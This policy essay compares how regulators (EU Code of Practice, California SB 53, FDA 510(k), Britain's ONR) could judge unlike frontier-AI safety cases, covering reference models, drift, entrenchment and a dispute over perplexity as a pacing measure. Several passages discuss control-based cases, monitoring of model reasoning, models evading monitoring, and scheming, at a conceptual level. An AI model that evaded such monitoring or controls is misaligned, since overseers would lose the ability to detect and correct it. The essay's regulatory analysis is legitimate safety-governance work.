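Measure 4.1 requires the developer to set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), the criteria must include tiers that the developer defines in terms of the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, but can't use them in place of capabilities.

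This may favour capability-limitation cases, but it doesn't exclude control-based ones. Two developers could use the same three cyber tiers. One reports that its model has not reached the first tier and that ordinary precautions are enough. The other reports that its model has reached the second tier but not the third, and that it has put in place the safeguards its own framework requires at the second. Both can comply, but the second developer's control-based case partly depends on capability tests, because it has to claim that its model lacks the capabilities that define the third tier.

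The two developers may not use the same tiers, because each defines its own and decides which safeguards go with them. One company's second tier could be another's third. The Code requires each developer to justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, but it sets no common limit that both must meet. If each satisfies its own criteria, the AI Office knows that both have been consistent, but not that they are equally safe.

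The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its abilities, and safeguards that someone disables or bypasses. A capability-limitation case is most exposed to the first two problems, and a control-based case to the last. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the Code doesn't specify its size.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

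The Code has one formal method for comparing the safety of two models. Appendix 2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The developer then doesn't have to find independent evaluators to test the new model for that risk or, after release, give others free access to study it. If the new model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months.

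The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about it, including its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
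3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition is weaker than the railway rule, which requires a reference to have proved itself in use and to still qualify for approval today. A model from before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the full assessment. For a newer model, the AI Office only has to have received the report, and the Code doesn't require it to agree with the developer's conclusion. The third condition gives some protection, since a serious incident or a newly discovered fault could disqualify the reference.

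The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's model. The developer would need all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters, and rivals don't normally share these. A published model might qualify if its maker had also disclosed enough about how it works.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
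2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

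The developer also has to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Applying Appendix 2 to unlike cases

A hypothetical example shows which comparisons these conditions can handle. Suppose the risk is a cyberattack, and the reference model scores 70 on a general benchmark and 40 on a cyber benchmark. It runs with filters and monitoring software, and its developer has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

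| New model | General score | Cyber score | Safeguards | Result under Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | 70 | 39 | Same as the reference | Qualifies if the developer foresees no new route to harm and knows of no other relevant difference |
| Better at most things, but not at cyberattack | 78 | 38 | Same as the reference | Fails on the general score, unless the increase counts as minor |
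| Much more capable, with a control-based case | 85 | 75 | Far stronger than the reference | Fails on both scores |
| Weak, with a capability-limitation case | 55 | 15 | None | Passes on both scores, but the developer must show that the lack of safeguards doesn't materially raise the risk |

The test works well for the small update, where repeating the whole assessment would add little.

The much more capable model fails however good its safeguards are. The developer has to run the benchmarks to draw out the model's full abilities, so refusals and filters shouldn't lower the scores. The model's safeguards might well leave the public safer than the reference model does, but the developer can't use them to offset the higher scores. The model will probably fail the first condition too, because somebody who got past the safeguards could use it to carry out attacks that the reference model couldn't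 help with.

The weak model passes on its benchmark scores, but the reference model may be acceptable only because filters block its most useful answers. A weaker model with no filters could give an attacker more or less help than the filtered reference model, and the scores don't show which. To find out, the developer would need something like a non-inferiority trial with volunteers, which is the kind of work that Appendix 2 was supposed to make unnecessary.

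The generally better model is an example of how the test can be too strict even for a capability-limitation case. Its cyber score has fallen and its safeguards are unchanged, but it fails because it has improved at other things. The caution is reasonable because general ability often makes a model more useful to an attacker in ways that a quick cyber benchmark misses. But developers can rarely use the shortcut for a new frontier model, since they usually release one because it is more capable than the last.

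Interpretability evidence plays only a small part in the test. Appendix 2 takes account of "known" differences in the models' tendencies, and a developer that never looks inside its model may not know of any. Two models with the same scores and safeguards could have different aims, and the new one would still qualify unless somebody had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Inspecting a model's internals can therefore disqualify it if a relevant difference is found, but a good result can't make up for scores that are too high.

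Appendix 2 is a test for closely related models, and the Code uses it only to decide how much work a developer may skip. A model that fails the test can still be acceptable after a full assessment. If a control-based case fails it, a regulator shouldn't treat that as evidence that the case is weak.

### A public record of developers' choices

Since the Code leaves so much to developers, their reports may differ because of choices that a reader would mistake for technical necessities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make value judgements. Each developer would use it to record what it decided and on what principles. The office could then compare developers, identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. Martino Lena wants the next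 revision of the Code to include the taxonomy.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI assumed that it could and counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 20 tasks out of 100, refuses 40 and fails at the other 40. Its score is 60% under OpenAI's rule and 20% if refusals count as failures. Two developers could therefore report very different capabilities for identical models, and the one that used the less cautious rule would appear to have the safer model.

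In the second example, OpenAI changed the safety argument itself. It reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was relying less on control and more on trustworthiness. A regulator comparing Astra with another company's model would need to know this, because a red team's failure to defeat the monitoring would now support less of the safety case.

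Martino Lena also points to Anthropic, which did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Lena accepts that each decision may have been defensible, but argues that safety shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill.

The taxonomy would help compare unlike cases by separating disagreements about evidence from disagreements about what to count as safe, but it would not resolve either kind. Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to settle safety standards while the technology is moving so fast, and the proposal doesn't require developers to make particular choices. The AI Office could learn that one developer is an outlier without learning whether it is more careless or more careful than the others. Developers might also fill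 in the record with stock phrases, as companies often do with mandatory disclosures.

Under the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, so a developer that has signed the Code must still be able to defend its choices. Martino Lena writes that signing the Code also creates this presumption, which contradicts the guidelines.

### State laws in the United States

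California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

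The law defines a catastrophe partly by its size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. The company sets its own thresholds and must follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Under SB 53, one developer could promise to release only models that fail certain capability tests, while another promises to release only models whose safeguards have withstood red-teaming. Both comply if they keep their promises and truthfully describe what they did. The state compares each company's conduct with that company's framework and doesn't have to judge whether the two frameworks protect the public equally. A company with an undemanding framework may find it easier to comply.

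SB 53 has an equivalence rule, but only for reporting incidents. Reporting deadlines are much easier to compare than safety arguments. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal requirements instead.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If the state gave detailed guidance on what a good framework contains, for instance, developers might start treating it as a standard of adequacy, even though the statute doesn't set one.

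New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too. New York's legislature came closer to setting a standard for the models themselves. The bill it passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that test to any kind of safety case, though it would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state adopted a version closer to California's, based on published frameworks and incident reports. That version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

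### Proposals for a federal standard

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law setting a safety standard for frontier models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, argues that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that powerful developers write their own rules. Under the proposal, government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

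This would be a real standard of adequacy that applies equally to every developer. A developer with a capability-limitation case would argue that its model belongs at a low level, while one with a control-based case would accept a higher level and show that it has the safeguards that level requires. The examiners could then judge both cases without comparing them directly.

Whether the two outcomes were equally safe would depend on how well the agencies had matched safeguards to hazards. If they required too little at the higher levels, both models would pass even though the guarded one posed more risk to the public than the weak one. The agencies would also have to decide whether a developer may replace a required safeguard with another. A fixed list of safeguards would be easier for examiners to apply, but a developer with a better method would need an exception. The agencies could base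 that exception on the FAA's procedure for equivalence findings or on the objectives in Measure 6.2 of the EU's Code.

### The British position

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public teams for testing frontier models, but it is not a regulator. The experts behind the EU's Code praised its recruitment of technical staff but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce. It depends on developers to cooperate, as Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 illustrates. The institute can publish its findings, but it can't block a model's release because the safety case is inadequate.

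The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these limits in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which identifies ten gaps in how the country deals with AI risks. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Others include the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop.

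A British regulator comparing two unlike safety cases would run into these gaps in roughly that order. Without a definition of acceptable risk, it would have nothing to measure either case against. Without a right of access, it could examine the more cooperative developer closely but would have to take the other's word. If it found one case inadequate, it would still need the power to act. The committee also calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would most affect developers who publish their models' weights. A select committee can only recommend such changes, and the government would have to introduce legislation to give a regulator these powers.

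## How an equivalence test can entrench one approach

A regulator's choice of reference can affect which kinds of safety case developers write. Under the EU Code's test for "similarly safe" models, for instance, stronger safeguards can't make up for much higher capability scores. If a regulator used a test like this to decide which models may go on the market, developers would have good reason to avoid control-based cases, even sound ones.

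An equivalence test entrenches an approach if safety cases that use the approach pass more easily than equally sound cases that don't. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. The reference supplies the measurements. A regulator that has accepted a capability-limitation case already has proxy tasks and a threshold, so the easiest way to assess the next model is to run the same tasks.
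2. Reviewers learn the methods behind the reference. After ten such cases they know the usual mistakes in capability testing, but they may never have interviewed the night staff who answer a monitor's alerts.
3. Evidence accumulates for the reference approach, because developers keep using it and researchers keep studying it.
4. A newcomer has to prove itself in terms that fit it badly.

If all four are true, copying the reference will be cheaper and less risky for a developer than trying something new. Most developers will then copy it, which gives reviewers even more practice with it and puts the next newcomer at a greater disadvantage.

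A lack of evidence can make an equally safe new system fail, even when the measurement suits it. Suppose a regulator runs a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 percentage points, and the reference and two new systems all have a true bad-outcome rate of 10%. The reference and the new system that uses a familiar method have 4,000 trials each, so that new system would pass more than 99% of the time. The other new system uses an unfamiliar method and has only 500 trials, so it would pass about 56% of the time.

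This may be fair, since 500 trials give less reason for confidence than 4,000. But it entrenches the established approach when the newcomer can't collect more trials because nobody is allowed to use the system until it has passed.

The argument depends most on the claim that the terms fit the newcomer badly. A regulator could avoid this by measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on the method, such as how many volunteers complete a stand-in for a dangerous task with the system's help. Nobody has found such an outcome for scheming. The regulator has to measure what the model can do, what the safeguards stop or what the model aims at, and each choice suits one kind of case. Entrenchment is therefore harder to avoid for scheming than for misuse.

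### The 510(k) route for medical devices

American law has used an equivalence test for medical devices for half a century. Before 1976, most devices reached the market without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress then sorted devices into three classes by risk. For the highest class, which includes implantable pacemakers, manufacturers normally have to show that the device is safe and effective. For the middle class, they usually only have to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. People call this route 510(k), after the section of the law that contains it.

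After 35 years, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the route. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's report, sets out the legal definition, which dates from 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, with clinical data if the FDA thinks them necessary. The device must also not raise "different questions of safety and efficacy".

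That last condition could shut out a new approach. A device might be safer than its predicate and still fail because it can go wrong in a new way. Under the same rule, a control-based case for an AI model would probably fail when compared with a reference case based on capability limits, because whether staff respond to alerts is a different question from whether the model can do the harm.

In practice, the FDA rarely refused a device for this reason. About 15% of its 510(k) decisions on middle- and high-risk devices in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 concerned devices with new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those substantially equivalent. This is evidence against the simplest entrenchment argument, that the test blocks unfamiliar technology.

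However, the figure leaves out manufacturers who never applied because they expected to fail, and those who changed a design to keep it close to a predicate. The Institute of Medicine found that 510(k) was generally faster and cheaper than full approval, which encouraged manufacturers to prefer it. The Institute couldn't determine whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation because the necessary information didn't exist.

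The Institute objected mainly that the route didn't establish safety. Most chains of predicates led back to devices from before 1976, which the FDA had classified by type without assessing individual products. Manufacturers could also use an unsafe device as a predicate until the FDA removed it from the market, and the agency's data systems couldn't trace the history of its decisions. The Institute concluded that the FDA could not turn 510(k) into a real evaluation of safety while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process. But it saw no public-health crisis, and thought that long use gave at least some confidence in the older devices.

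Later research found a link between recalled predicates and further recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products with a high probability of harming or killing people. The researchers identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

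A manufacturer may have copied a fault along with the design, but some kinds of device may also be harder to make safely. The FDA could not always have known about the problem in time, either. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that the predicate's recall preceded the FDA's clearance of the next generation in only about a quarter of cases.

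Full approval doesn't have an obviously better record. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. After nine years, the chance of a recall was about 13% for 510(k) devices and 32% for devices with full approval. For Class I recalls, it was 0.9% and 5.8%. A regulator can't judge the two routes by comparing recall rates, because devices with full approval are riskier by definition and the FDA more often requires studies of them after release.

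A stricter review may also miss the features that matter. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes research on 193 high-risk medical devices with full approval. Most observable characteristics of the devices, their trials and their regulatory history were not significantly associated with recalls. The researchers concluded that the FDA needs strong surveillance after release.

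### De Novo as a way out

Under the 1976 law, a new kind of device has no predicate, so it automatically goes into the highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers, even if it is not especially dangerous. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer show directly that the device is safe and effective. The FDA can then place it in the middle class, and later manufacturers of similar devices can use it as a predicate.

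In 2011, the Institute of Medicine found De Novo slow and difficult for both the FDA and manufacturers, but thought a modified version might replace 510(k). It suggested a pilot programme with more outside experts, earlier meetings with applicants and faster development of controls for each type of device. If a device had little track record, the FDA could clear it on condition that the manufacturer kept collecting data. This would let a newcomer that lacks evidence gather it under supervision.

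### Drift

A regulator that avoids entrenchment can still face drift, in which each new system is slightly riskier than the last. Drift can happen even if every developer uses the same approach. It starts when the regulator allows a new system to be a little riskier than its reference and then makes that system the reference for the next one.

If the first reference has risk *R*, each newcomer may be worse by a proportion *m*, and every newcomer uses the whole allowance, the risk after *n* comparisons is

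*R*(1 + *m*)^*n*

The table starts from a reference with a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000, and the regulator's limit is 10 in 100,000. With an allowance of 10%, eight comparisons multiply the risk by 2.14, which raises it to 10.7 in 100,000.

| Number of comparisons | Highest risk per 100,000 if each system is compared with the one before | Highest risk per 100,000 if each system is compared with the original |
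|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 5.5 |

The eighth system exceeds the limit, although it and every system before it passed the test. This is the worst case, since a developer may use none of the allowance or may make its system safer. But safety costs money, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to use the full allowance.

Surgical meshes show how long such chains can become. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, Mersilene Mesh, was on the market before 1976 and has 183. On the FDA's website, the researchers found no public evidence for two of the eleven, which predated the law, and no summaries for six. The summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests but gave no details of them and no clinical data. An outsider therefore had no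 way to check whether later meshes were worse than earlier ones.

Drift can also occur within a single product. A manufacturer with full approval can modify its device through supplements to the original application. According to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, an average of one more supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. This doesn't show that supplements cause recalls, but Dubin and colleagues note that supplements often rest on weak clinical data or none, and may eventually add up to an essentially different device.

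A frontier developer that updates its model every six weeks would make eight comparisons in less than a year. The EU Code limits drift by requiring a full risk assessment of most reference models. But it lets developers disregard minor increases in benchmark scores and doesn't specify how many minor increases add up to a major one.

Tightening the margin slows drift but makes entrenchment worse. In the earlier example, three systems were equally safe and the margin was 3 percentage points. If the regulator halves the margin, the new system with 4,000 trials passes about 61% of the time instead of 99%, and the one with 500 trials passes about 18% of the time instead of 56%. The regulator therefore can't solve both problems by adjusting the margin.

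### Whether capability tiers favour one kind of case

Under the EU Code, a model's risk tier depends on what the model can do. In a capability-limitation case, the test results that determine the tier also support the claim that the model is safe. A developer with a control-based case has to run both the capability tests and tests of its safeguards. Reviewers are also likely to have more experience with capability tests than with safeguard tests.

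Some of the extra work that capability tiers add to a control-based case is reasonable. A model that can't do the harm needs no safeguards against it, so it makes sense to ask about capability first. A control-based case already needs capability results to compare the model with the red team. A model that reaches a higher tier can still be released if its developer has suitable safeguards.

An interpretability-based case is at a greater disadvantage. Suppose two models reach the same tier for loss of control, and one developer has good evidence from its model's internals that the model has no harmful aims. Both models stay in that tier, because tiers are based on ability. The developer gets credit for its evidence only if its own framework includes a rule for crediting such evidence and it can justify that rule to the regulator.

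The advantage for capability-limitation cases may not last. As models pass the higher tiers, fewer developers will be able to argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, and regulators may start to treat filters, monitoring and red-teaming as the normal way to make a capable model safe. They would then compare other cases against control-based ones. A developer relying on interpretability might have to report how many jailbreaks its method stops, even though the method was not designed to stop them.

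### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a common measure for frontier models. They were discussing how to pace AI development, but a regulator choosing a measure for very different safety cases would face some of the same problems.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after pretraining (the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text) and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece of text before seeing it, and there are *N* pieces, then

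log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

with the sum running over all *N* pieces. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As he describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

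OpenAI both proposed the measure and supplied the test. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that it measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. The results were informative, since log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores vary with the data and with how a model divides up text, which makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic published its own curve with Kaplan's reply, but according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping a secret test set and scoring every model per character.

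Kaplan's other objections would apply even to a neutral test set. Loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
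| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a company could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong.

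A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

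The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a convincing argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool. Mowshowitz accepts that it misses at least half the picture but still finds it highly useful. He also quotes Cotra, of METR, calling perplexity "a natural metric to track".

Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* separately proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates computing power.

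Anthropic already had its own version of the capability index, and OpenAI already had its perplexity figures. Each company prefers measures it knows well, as the entrenchment argument predicts. That doesn't make either company wrong, but a regulator should have somebody else choose the test set and run the tests. Kaplan partly addresses this by proposing that outside auditors work inside the companies and verify the figures.

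The dispute also shows that a measure can distort development in two ways. Developers put their effort into whatever the measure doesn't cover if a regulator limits it, as with a cap on loss, and they focus on scoring well if the regulator approves models for good scores. An equivalence test based on capability scores could have both effects, since developers would keep the scores low and might neglect safeguards that don't help them pass.

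### The case for keeping a reference

A reference makes decisions more predictable. Before spending a year building a system, a developer can work out what it will have to show, and the regulator can reuse its earlier work. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), the researcher Karaca-Mandic says that 510(k) "energizes innovation and competition" and that more guidance on certain characteristics could make it safer. The Institute of Medicine found no data that could confirm or refute the claim about innovation.

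A fixed reference also makes it harder for developers to get favorable treatment. Developers who can propose their own measures will tend to choose those that make their models look best, and a small regulator may struggle to prove that the choice was self-serving. With a common test, outsiders can at least see when the regulator makes an exception.

The regulator is right to put the burden of proof on untested methods. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones. If 90% of the cases that use an established method are sound, about 2% of the approved cases will be unsound. If only half of the cases that use a new method are sound, the same scrutiny will leave about 17% of the approved cases unsound. To reach the same level of safety, reviewers have to apply a stricter standard to cases that use the new method.

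This argument justifies asking a newcomer for more evidence, but only of a kind that the newcomer's method can produce. A regulator can reasonably tell a developer with a control-based case to find a second red team, but not to make the model fail a capability test, because the developer concedes from the outset that the model would pass.

### Remedies

The regulator could accept several references, for example one capability-limitation case and one control-based case, and let each developer use the one closer to its own case. This would reduce the problem of badly fitting measurements, but only if both references met the same standard, since developers would otherwise choose the weaker one. Developers might also combine parts of both. The study that Medical Xpress describes found more recalls among devices that cited several predicates, perhaps because a new combination can fail in ways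 that the separate devices did not. A developer that takes its capability threshold from one reference and its monitoring from another should therefore have to test the combination. Regulators could not add an interpretability-based reference until a developer produced a case good enough to serve as one.

Expiry dates would stop developers from relying on an old reference indefinitely, and they are easier to introduce at the beginning. Fierce Biotech reports that Congress would have to amend the law to stop manufacturers from relying on recalled predicates. But age is a poor guide to whether a reference is safe. The study of multiple predicates also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, possibly because faults in older products have had time to be discovered. A regulator should set a review date for each reference and suspend it earlier if a serious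 incident occurs or someone finds a new way around its safeguards. A suspension should also reopen every later decision that relied on the reference, which requires the kind of record the FDA lacked in 2011.

If the regulator states its criteria as functions, as the NRC did for nuclear containment, a new approach no longer has to resemble the reference approach. This removes the cause of entrenchment more directly than the other remedies. It works only to the extent that people agree on the function and can measure it, and they can't yet do either for scheming. Reviewers may also fall back on the tests they know. If every accepted example of "criminals get no serious help" relies on the same capability benchmark, that benchmark will become the criterion in practice.

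A separate route like De Novo for new methods would be the most useful remedy for frontier AI in the near term. A developer with an unfamiliar argument could get permission for a limited release, for instance to 1,000 vetted users for three months, if it shared its monitoring data and let outside teams attack the safeguards. If the evidence held up, the regulator could permit wider use and publish the case as a new reference. Experience with De Novo suggests that the route must not be much slower or more expensive than the ordinary one, or developers will change their designs to avoid it. It also must not be easier, or developers with weak conventional cases will relabel them as new. The route doesn't suit a model whose developer wants to publish the weights, because nobody can withdraw them after three months.

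None of these remedies reliably stops drift. The regulator needs a fixed floor to do that, a minimum level of safety that every system must meet however well it compares with its reference. In the table above, a floor set at the regulator's limit would have stopped the eighth system. Enforcing a floor requires some estimate of absolute risk, which is what regulators of frontier AI find hardest to get. Until they have one, they could require each new model to pass against the original reference as well as the latest, and require the developer to keep the original available for testing. The eighth successive model could then exceed the original's risk, whatever it was, by at most 10% rather than 114%.

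## A comparison worked from start to finish

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted four different reactor designs between 2012 and 2022, judging them all by one set of principles. Its work is a useful starting point for an AI regulator deciding on two very different safety cases.

### Four reactors under one set of principles

In ONR's Generic Design Assessment, a company submits a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. The process is voluntary, but the government expects designers to use it. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means the design is suitable for construction in Britain. The operator still needs a site licence and permission to build.

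ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) are mostly guidance for inspectors, and most of them use the word "should". Inspectors choose the principles relevant to the facility and put the overall balance of safety ahead of satisfying each one. The principles rest on a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Even when the risk is already low, a company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

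ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), on the EPR reactor, says that compliance with the principles "is not mandatory" but tends to make acceptance more straightforward. A designer who departs from them has to show "equivalence to the outcomes associated with the use of the principles", and inspectors may need to examine the alternative in greater depth.

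ONR is now revising the principles. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules for UK's* (2026) reports that a government taskforce found the regulatory system too complex, and that ONR expected to publish the final text in December 2026. The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the equivalence rule but drops the warning about greater depth. It also asks companies to disclose where AI has substantially influenced the content of a safety case.

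ONR works through a safety case in stages. For the HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, inspectors spent a year on the main claims, then 15 months on the arguments and 23 months on the evidence, according to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022). They checked a sample of the documents, because the companies submitted more than 3,400 in the last stage alone.

Inspectors also sort the problems they find by seriousness. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.'s UK ABWR* (2017) explains the labels. A Regulatory Observation is a possible shortfall that the designer has to work on. A Regulatory Issue is serious enough to prevent acceptance. An Assessment Finding stays open after acceptance, usually because only the future operator can settle it. ONR raised one of the ABWR's two Regulatory Issues in 2015 over inadequate analysis of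 accident probabilities, and Hitachi-GE took until 2017 to resolve it.

ONR handled the two earlier designs a little differently. In 2011 it gave the EPR and the AP1000 interim acceptance, each with a list of "GDA Issues" that it considered significant but resolvable. Each designer had to write a plan for resolving each issue, and ONR published the plans. Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000, then paused for about three years, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017).

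| Design | Length of assessment | Problems to resolve before full acceptance | Findings left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | July 2007 to December 2012 | 31 GDA Issues | Listed in separate reports on each topic |
| AP1000 | 2007 to March 2017, including the pause | 51 GDA Issues | 708 |
| ABWR | April 2013 to December 2017 | 2 Regulatory Issues and 82 Regulatory Observations | 201 |
| HPR1000 | January 2017 to February 2022 | 60 Regulatory Observations | 243 |

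The observations include those from the environmental regulators. The table isn't a safety ranking, because ONR changed its categories over time and many findings concern details that nobody could have settled yet. The AP1000 had more than three times as many findings as the ABWR, but both received the same confirmation.

ONR had an easier comparison to make than an AI regulator would. All four reactors are water-cooled, although the ABWR boils water in its core and sends the steam straight to the turbine, while the other three keep the water in the core under pressure. Inspectors could draw on decades of experience with both types, and they had time to spend more than 20,000 inspector days on the ABWR alone.

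Britain's nuclear regulators told ministers in September how they would speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government wants to shorten design assessments to two years. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

### Eight steps and their precedents

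A regulator could compare two very different AI safety cases in eight steps. Each step has some precedent, but the combination was devised for this example, and no regulator has tried it on frontier models.

| Step | Published practice | Constructed for this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the system, setting, harm and period | *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends it, and ONR ties its acceptance to a fixed version of the design | Holding two developers to the same wording |
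| 2. Restate both top-level claims in one form | Bishop and colleagues pair a claimed risk with a level of confidence | Turning a claim about a model's aims into a claimed risk |
| 3. List the load-bearing assumptions | ONR requires designers to record assumptions and pass them to the operator | The particular assumptions |
| 4. Build a counter-case to each | The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case built three | Using the counter-cases to set a figure for doubt |
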